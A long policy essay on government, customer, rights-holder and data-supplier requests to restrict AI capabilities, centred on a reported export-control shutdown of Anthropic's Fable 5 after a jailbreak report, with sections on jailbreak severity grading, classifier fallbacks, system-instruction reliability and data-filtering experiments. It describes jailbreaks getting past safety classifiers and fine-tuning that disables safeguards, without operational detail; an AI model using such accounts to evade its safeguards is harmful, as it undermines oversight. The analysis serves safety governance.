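Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic rates that model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, an ability useful to both network defenders and attackers. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The company released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that block risky requests about cybersecurity and biology.

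When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, usually answers instead. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's early figure that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without this fallback. Anthropic admitted in advance that the classifiers would stop some harmless requests. It had set them to react even to requests that were probably benign, with a larger "safety margin" than for any earlier model.

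Anthropic had therefore suppressed the hacking ability in Fable 5 and restricted access to it in Mythos 5, but had not removed it from the model, so the public product's safety depended on its safeguards.

### The demand and the shutdown

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

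The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, the administration's former "AI czar", wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the gap or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the gap (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

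An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.

In both accounts, the government asked for a withdrawal before it issued an order, and Anthropic did not comply with the request. Neither account establishes whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix the problem instead. A company can switch a model off in 90 minutes, but it can't train and test a new classifier in that time.

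The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign employees at Anthropic's offices. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

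On its face, the letter demanded only that access be restricted by nationality. It is not known to have named a capability to remove, a fix to make, or a test that would end the controls. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to the models for all users, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. The company's other models stayed online.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the government had given Anthropic its evidence and an opportunity to fix the problem, what criteria it would use to lift the controls, and who would decide. A specification would normally settle these points before a shutdown.

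### A cyber weapon or a minor flaw

According to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic described it as narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor software flaws, all of them already known, and that other public models could find them too.

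When Anthropic later tested this claim, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic also disclosed, as its first statement had not, that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

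This comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not unusually dangerous. But Anthropic designed and ran the tests itself, and it had a great deal of money at stake. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Moussouris is an outside expert, but Anthropic had given her the report.

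The government has not published any evidence for its view. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had supposedly justified a shutdown, and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong".

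In the government's defense, officials may have been worried about what the jailbreak could lead to, while Anthropic was judging what it had produced. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards could expose the full hacking ability of Mythos, whereas a gap in GPT-5.5's exposes only what GPT-5.5 can do. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This is a sensible reason to investigate a small gap urgently, but a weaker reason for a worldwide shutdown unless someone has shown that the gap extends further. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

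Other motives may have played a part. The news site Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The Pentagon had also labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, but the lack of a published finding makes his denial much harder to believe.

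### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

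The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying it to every country and every use.

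The harder question is what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three answers.

The weights are the easiest part of the model to treat as an export, because anyone who obtains them can run a copy. But they stay under Anthropic's control when a customer uses the model over the internet. A ban on exporting them would affect the company's foreign employees, possibly including people needed to repair the safeguards, but not ordinary users.

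The model's outputs might also count as "technology", which the rules define to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items. That could cover instructions for a cyberattack. But a total ban on foreign users would then make sense only if the classifiers fail to stop such outputs, so this argument depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. Mayer Brown adds that the letter doesn't identify any controlled item for which the models are necessary.

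The broadest answer is that remote use of the model is an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote use. The bill suggests that legislators thought the bureau lacked this power, though Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency may already have.

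The House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler said in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

One customer, an American company called Legion LegalTech that has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may not rule on the order.

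Even on the government's reading, export law only determines who may receive a model, so the department could not use it to order Anthropic to retrain Fable 5 or build a classifier. But the department could withhold a licence until Anthropic offered something acceptable, which gave it much the same leverage as an order would have.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could choose its users. Lutnick reserved the right to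 change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

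The main technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. A persistent user could still get through, but Anthropic maintains that the model's output in these rare cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

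With the repair, the classifier flags more harmless requests from legitimate users during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so a requester that had set a limit on over-blocking couldn't tell from the announcement whether Fable 5 would meet it.

None of this removed the hacking ability from the model. Anthropic was selling that ability to Glasswing partners through Mythos 5, so removing it would have destroyed a product that the government had just approved for organisations defending critical infrastructure. The government accepted better suppression for the public and limited access to everything else to a controlled list of users.

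The models had already returned when Anthropic first published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. The list relies on the idea of *dual use*, meaning that the same task can serve attackers or defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
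| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Often allow, though the safety margin still blocks a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging; fixing known flaws; installing security updates | Allow |

This describes the forbidden and neighbouring tasks much better than anything known from the government's side. It still lacks pass marks, and as other companies' models improve, more kinds of flaw-finding will move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one even if Fable 5 doesn't change.

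A provider can also reduce over-blocking later, as Anthropic did in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe in detail which harmless uses were exempt, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about symptoms and laboratory results. But it still passes toxicology questions that Anthropic considers dual-use to a weaker model, so the antidote researchers whom the health ministry wanted to protect would probably need special access.

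### Grading safeguard failures

The June dispute was partly about jailbreak severity, which the industry had no agreed way to measure. Anthropic is drafting a measure with four criteria alongside Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a rival proposal from the think tank CNAS, also has four criteria, three of which largely match Anthropic's.

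| What the grader judges | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what is already available | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different tasks it works on | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| How easily other people can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponisation | No separate criterion |
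| Whether it works in one exchange, a longer conversation or a long autonomous task | No separate criterion | Depth |

In Anthropic's draft, the grader combines the four scores into a level from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader can raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is level 0.

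Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, because the draft assumes no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that jailbreak would probably also get a zero for capability gain, and nothing else about it would count towards the score. The rule is reasonable in principle, since an attacker gains little from breaking into Fable 5 to get what GPT-5.5 offers freely. But under this rule, the company's main argument against the government would settle any similar dispute. It also means a dangerous ability stops counting once a competitor or an open-weight model makes it widely available, even if it can do just as much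 harm.

Much therefore depends on who makes the comparison. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. Depending on the result, the response could range from a patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access. Under this system, the government might have repeated Anthropic's eight-model test before deciding whether to shut down Fable 5.

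Anthropic also made four commitments to the government when it announced the return of Fable 5:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
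- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary industry standard.

According to DW, Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that one reason was Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively. But Anthropic did not publicly promise any failure rate, limit on over-blocking or date for a new test. It would prefer a process set out in statute, and said so even on the night it shut the models down.

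### OpenAI's delayed release

The White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy made a similar request to OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6, asking the company to limit the model at first to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

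On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from defenders and everyone else. The company also used the preview to check whether legitimate users could still do their normal work with the safeguards on, which a good specification would require.

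CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He is not reported to have specified the changes, so the delay may have produced better safeguards, minor adjustments or mostly paperwork.

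OpenAI's delay was much less disruptive than Anthropic's shutdown because nobody outside the preview programme relied on GPT-5.6 yet. There was also less to challenge, since the government had issued no order. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide on their own releases. Executive Order 14,409 likewise creates no licensing requirement. But OpenAI agreed to the limits while Fable 5 was still offline, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now know the export-control bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

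## Requests from business customers, rights holders and data suppliers

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline with a letter, but private parties don't have that power. A business customer can move its spending to another provider, a film studio can sue for copyright infringement, and a supplier of training data can rely on the terms of supply. Of the three, business customers have the most controls to choose from, but most of these don't change the model itself.

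### What a business customer can switch off

Suppose a company builds a homework helper for schools on someone else's foundation model and wants it never to explain how to make a toxin. The company doesn't hold the weights, and other customers use the same model, but it can use controls that act while the model runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) catalogues twenty of these controls and compares them with what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI documented in May 2026.

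Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer some way to block content, but they divide the work between provider and customer differently. Amazon's Bedrock service sells a filter with harm categories and adjustable thresholds. Google's Vertex AI lets customers choose among five thresholds for each of four categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Customers can't adjust Google's filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data. OpenAI provides a free classifier, which the customer's own software has to call before or after the model answers. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers and signals to the customer's software when the model has refused.

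Google's closest filter category for blocking toxin recipes is "dangerous content", and Google decides what that category covers. The homework company can make the filter stricter, but this may also block chemistry lessons.

| Other controls | What the providers offered | Effect on the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Roles for staff; limits on which computers can connect | Restricts who can use it |
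| Location | Processing in chosen regions | Restricts where the model runs |
| Tools | Rules on which tools the model may use and with what inputs | Limits what the model can do with it |
| Usage caps | Limits on requests or amounts of text per minute | Limits how much anyone can use it |
| Suspension | Slowing, suspending or ending a customer's access | Withholds the whole model |

Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty controls, including filters and everything in this table, as deployable now, meaning that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. The rating doesn't mean that a control would satisfy a regulator. The other five are mostly ways of measuring or proving what happened, such as a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. The homework company can therefore buy a filter today, but it has to trust the provider that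 the model behind the filter is the one the company tested.

How well the controls work depends on who is trying to get around them. Ansari judged thirteen of the twenty adequate against a user with few resources, such as a curious pupil, six against a moderately capable user and three against one with the resources of a state. None is adequate if a state-level adversary operates the service itself, because almost all of them rely on the operator's cooperation. These are mostly one researcher's judgements, though a second person re-rated the readiness of seven controls and gave five of them the same rating.

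A company can go further and have a custom version of the model fine-tuned on its own examples. This changes the weights, but training a model to refuse usually suppresses an ability without removing it. Research that Ansari cites found that fine-tuning can also disable a model's existing safeguards. A company that commissions a custom model to stop one behaviour should therefore check that the model still refuses what it refused before. A filter that runs separately on the provider's servers can survive such retraining.

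The contract terms in Ansari's survey mainly give the provider power over the customer. Anthropic can slow, suspend or terminate the access of a customer that breaks its usage policy. Google requires customers to consent to a special addendum before they use certain advanced models, including Claude Mythos and Fable. The addendum sets out how Google can revoke that consent. OpenAI promises notice before it retires a model. As Ansari describes them, none of these terms guarantees that a model will lack a particular ability.

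Model retirement is a particular problem for the homework company because its test results apply only to the old model. The company may also need new testing software, since OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation platform, which customers could use for such tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026.

### Rules written in plain language

The easiest control to apply is a *system instruction*, a standing text the company gives the model to follow in every conversation, such as "Do not explain how to make poisons". Writing one takes no technical skill, and the company can change it in minutes.

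Whether the model will obey is much less certain. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers that made claims about such instructions and found contradictory evidence on nearly every use of them. Some studies found that explicit safety rules reduced unsafe answers or blocked a significant share of malicious requests. Others found that models lost track of instructions in long conversations, broke explicit prohibitions, or followed a user's lower-priority instruction more reliably than the higher-priority one. Changing the order of the rules could also change the results.

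The review covers papers from 2022 to 2025 and classifies their claims without rerunning the experiments, so it can't be used to estimate how often a current model would fail to follow the homework company's instruction. But it is a good reason to test an instruction on hundreds of questions before relying on it, including questions that come late in a long conversation.

As a customer, the US government has relied on such instructions. Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor may show that it meets the neutrality rule by disclosing its system instructions, among other documents. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget that December lists these instructions among the "enterprise-level controls" that agencies can ask about. According to Neumann and colleagues, the guidance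 describes how to evaluate a model's outputs for bias but not how to check that the instructions have any effect. They warn that this can create a "false sense of control".

The order also concerns how a model behaves by default, and doesn't ask for a capability to be removed. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, but the rule exempts judgements that the user prompts, so a compliant model can still write a partisan speech for an official who requests one. A system instruction is a sensible way to set this default behaviour, provided that someone tests it.

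The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is somewhat better on this point, because under it evaluators receive the model's system instructions. But it doesn't require providers to record changes to those instructions or repeat the evaluation after a change. A provider can rewrite the instructions overnight, so evaluators could approve a version that is no longer in use.

### When customers want opposite things

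A homework company may want a model that won't discuss making toxins, while a poison-control centre using the same model may need it to. If the provider removed the knowledge from the shared weights for the homework company, the poison-control centre would lose it too. The provider could maintain two models, but it would have to train, test and run both.

Providers usually handle such conflicts by giving their own basic rules priority, followed by the rules of the business building the product and then the individual user's preferences. The homework company can prohibit the discussion in its own product without requiring the poison-control centre to do the same. But customers can't override the provider's basic rules. If those forbid the discussion, the poison-control centre needs a special arrangement, like the one that gives vetted organisations Mythos 5 while the public gets Fable 5.

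This arrangement favours requesters who want a model to do less over those who want it to do more. Neumann and colleagues add that a multinational provider may apply a restriction adopted for one country to all its customers, because a single set of rules is simpler to run. A model with separable parts would ease the conflict, because the provider could switch off a part for one customer and keep it for another. Researchers have begun to experiment with such designs.

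Some customers are powerful enough to demand that a provider lift its restrictions. Neumann and colleagues warn that governments can use their purchasing power to get safety rules weakened or removed, and cite Anthropic's public statements about its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. The dispute was about permission, since the Pentagon objected to limits on how it could use abilities Claude already had.

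Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over usage limits is relevant to removal requests because a provider can bargain over permission only while the ability exists. Anthropic could have lifted its limits by changing a contract. If it had removed an ability from the weights, it would have had to retrain the model to satisfy the Pentagon, and might have failed. A requester who expects the provider to come under political pressure later therefore has a reason to insist on removal, even if a filter would work just as well today. But removal would also take the ability away from every other customer, including those whose uses nobody objects to.

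### Depending on a model that others can withdraw

A business customer's own controls don't help if someone else has the whole model withdrawn. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off every customer, including companies in Europe and Asia that had no part in the dispute. Those companies had no recourse for 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). Alex Szabo, founder of the company TeakCharge, told McCann that "a frontier model can now go dark on a government's word" and advised customers to plan for a second model in their contracts.

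This is good advice for keeping a service running, but it doubles the work for a customer that needs a particular capability to be absent. The homework company would have to test the backup model for toxin recipes as carefully as the first, and repeat the tests whenever either provider made a change. Otherwise, the unwanted ability could return when the main model becomes unavailable and the backup replaces it.

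When Fable 5 came back, it blocked harmless coding requests more often and had revised access terms. McCann reports that standard enterprise subscriptions included no allowance for the model, so businesses had to pay for all use through credits, and accounts that hadn't activated credits couldn't use it. Customers therefore had to check both their software and their budgets before resuming work.

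### Hollywood's demands over Seedance

Film studios and other rights holders can make demands without being customers. They began doing so over OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 in October 2025. In February 2026, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released Seedance 2.0, which makes video clips from text and other material. A generated clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt soon went viral.

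On 13 February, Mann (2026) reported in *MPA's Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement* that Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, had called on ByteDance to "immediately cease its infringing activity". The association represents the major Hollywood studios. Disney then sent the first formal letter, objecting to videos with recognisable elements of Marvel and Star Wars. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards, but did not explain how, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026).

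Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures also sent letters. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association sent its own, its first to a major AI company. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that the letter included examples of infringing clips and gave ByteDance until 27 February to confirm in writing what specific steps it had taken. The letter was more demanding than Ofcom's first contact with X over Grok because it asked for completed steps as well as an explanation, but it left ByteDance to choose the remedy.

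The two sides also disagreed about who was responsible. ByteDance spoke of preventing unauthorised use "by users". The association replied that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' works without consent and released it without guardrails, as ArcaMax reported. Filtering users' requests is enough if users are the problem, but it does not remedy the training if that was unlawful.

According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, six studios demanded that ByteDance stop training on copyrighted material and block users from generating clips based on it. Ending that training would affect future models, and blocking would suppress those clips, but neither would remove what Seedance 2.0 had already learned about Marvel characters.

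Despite the letters, ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to its video-editing app CapCut while the dispute was unresolved and OpenAI was retreating from the video business. In August, about six months after the first letters, ByteDance and the association announced a memorandum of understanding covering the video and image generators in TikTok, CapCut and another ByteDance product, Dreamina. TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* reports that the new protections are in Seedance 2.5 and the image model Seedream 5.0 Pro, but that the two sides did not readily share specifics.

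Early results look favourable to the studios. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a short brief on a report by the trade publication Deadline, describes research in which Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to copy Hollywood material. The brief gives neither the number of attempts nor a failure rate, so the result is hard to compare with the Reuters tests of Grok.

ByteDance probably could not have met the demands by changing its training data alone. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as reference material for a single video, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). A user could upload pictures of a character the model had never seen and ask for a new scene. A studio that wants to prevent this needs ByteDance to check uploads and finished videos, even if the next model is trained without Hollywood films.

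Such checks are difficult because a picture of a superhero doesn't show whether the uploader owns the rights. A filter that blocks the character for everyone would also block the studio's own animators. ByteDance would need a way to verify licences if it wanted to sell its tools to the film industry, which its launch post names as one of the fields Seedance 2.5 serves.

### The UK Biobank withdrawal request

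Data suppliers have had this problem for longer. UK Biobank gives researchers access to health and genetic data on 500,000 British residents, who can withdraw at any time. By 2019 James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, had received an email saying that some participants had asked for their data not to be used anymore, but he had already trained an AI model on it.

In *A.I.'s un-learning problem*, Pastis (2023) used the case to show how hard it is to meet such a request. Zou could delete the participants' records from his files, but removing their influence from the model would have required retraining it from scratch.

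The wording was also ambiguous. The passage that Pastis quotes is about using the participants' data and doesn't mention models. One researcher might delete the records and keep using the trained model, while another might conclude that the model had to be deleted too. A supplier can avoid this by stating in the data agreement, before training begins, whether trained models must also be deleted.

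Unlike most data suppliers, UK Biobank knew whom to ask. Its email referred to a specific approved application, so it could trace the data to the researchers who had received it. Anasse Bari, a computer scientist at New York University, told Pastis that data often passes from site to site until its origin is hard to establish. A publisher whose articles reached a training set this way may not know which providers to write to, and has no agreement with them to enforce.

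Zou and his collaborators responded by working out how to delete data efficiently from simple models that sort records into clusters. Their methods did not work for the deep neural networks behind modern chatbots, and in 2019 the team suggested that developers might have to train such networks differently from the start. The German company Xayn took a similar approach in its search and recommendation product. It trained a small separate model for each user, which it could delete on request without changing the shared model.

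Researchers have since developed many more unlearning methods, but most developers still relied on filters when researchers briefed data protection regulators in 2025. A chatbot company that received Zou's email from a supplier today would therefore probably respond with a filter too.

Even perfect deletion might do little to reduce a model's capabilities. A medical model trained on data from 500,000 people would probably be just as capable without the data from a few dozen of them. A supplier could substantially change what a model can do only by withdrawing material that the developer can't replace, such as a rare collection of laboratory measurements, before training begins.

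## Experiments on removing a capability from a model

Leaving material out before training is also the best-tested way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. But a request like the health ministry's will usually concern a chatbot that already exists. Its provider can train a new model without the relevant material, alter the existing one, or put a classifier in front of it. If the provider planned ahead and built the model in parts, it can also switch one of them off. Researchers have tried all four methods, mostly on models far smaller than commercial chatbots.

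### Training without the dangerous material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch to test whether removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data keeps a model from learning the subject. They screened documents using a list of warning terms, such as "pathogen", that another language model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. They kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. In the strict version of the experiment, they removed all the others, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

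In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and kept the harmless ones, so the filter removed only 4.96%. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips and used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The model trained on unfiltered data scored about 50% on the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice proxy test for hazardous knowledge. The filtered models scored much lower, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models were substantially resistant for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The best safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

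The qualification "unrelated" is important because rejecting every document with two warning terms also rejects a lot of ordinary biology. The researchers deliberately erred on the side of removing too much, so a ministry that wanted to keep antidote advice would need to test for it separately.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. *Circuit breaking*, a form of extra training that scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous topics, helped prevent this. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents to read.

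Anthropic's results from the same month were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair learned from all the data, and the other from data without the documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On WMDP, the filtered model scored 30.8% and the unfiltered one 33.7%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing:

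(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Filtering did not significantly lower scores on prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge, or on ordinary chemistry and biology, which an overly broad filter would damage first. But on questions about the forbidden material, the filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing. The unfiltered model also knew little of this material to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a filter would affect a model that scores 80%. Anthropic describes the models only as medium-sized and doesn't give the share of data it removed.

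Chen and colleagues also compared several ways of detecting harmful documents, testing them on documents written by a language model. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document worked best but was too expensive for the whole collection, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. With this second check, filtering slightly *raised* the score on weapons questions. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones for the test results to apply to them.

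*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, among others, examines filtering individual tokens from training data rather than whole documents. In principle, a provider could keep a toxicology textbook in the data and remove only the passages on preparing poisons.

Filtering may have a drawback even when it works. Siddiqui and colleagues note that some researchers argue that a model which has never seen undesirable material represents it poorly, which makes the model harder to control later. For example, a chatbot that knows nothing about toxins might not recognise a recipe for one that a user pastes in, and so might explain the difficult step.

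Filtering is expensive mainly because it requires a new training run. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that such experiments are rare in public research because they are slow and expensive, and that the companies that can afford them are secretive about their training data. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for its 2025 open-weight model. A provider that had to repeat pre-training for a chatbot already on the market, and then test the result, could easily miss the 60-day deadline in the ministry's invented specification.

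### Two released models with reduced hacking skills

Moonshot AI filtered at a cheaper stage, the extensive further training that turned its earlier model Kimi K3 into the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's hacking skill rose steadily during that training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises the company's explanation that the skill came from security-related text in the general training data and from security tasks in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed both the text and the tasks.

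The company then tested how the cuts affected the model's ability to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code it had chosen. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the released K3.1 Pro solved 81% of these tasks, compared with 90.5% for the version without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

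The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3:

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17

A likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on the general programming skill that Moonshot wanted to keep. Anthropic saw a similar link in Claude Opus 5, though it wasn't trying to remove a capability. The model surpassed Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks without being specifically trained for them, which Anthropic attributes to general gains in capability.

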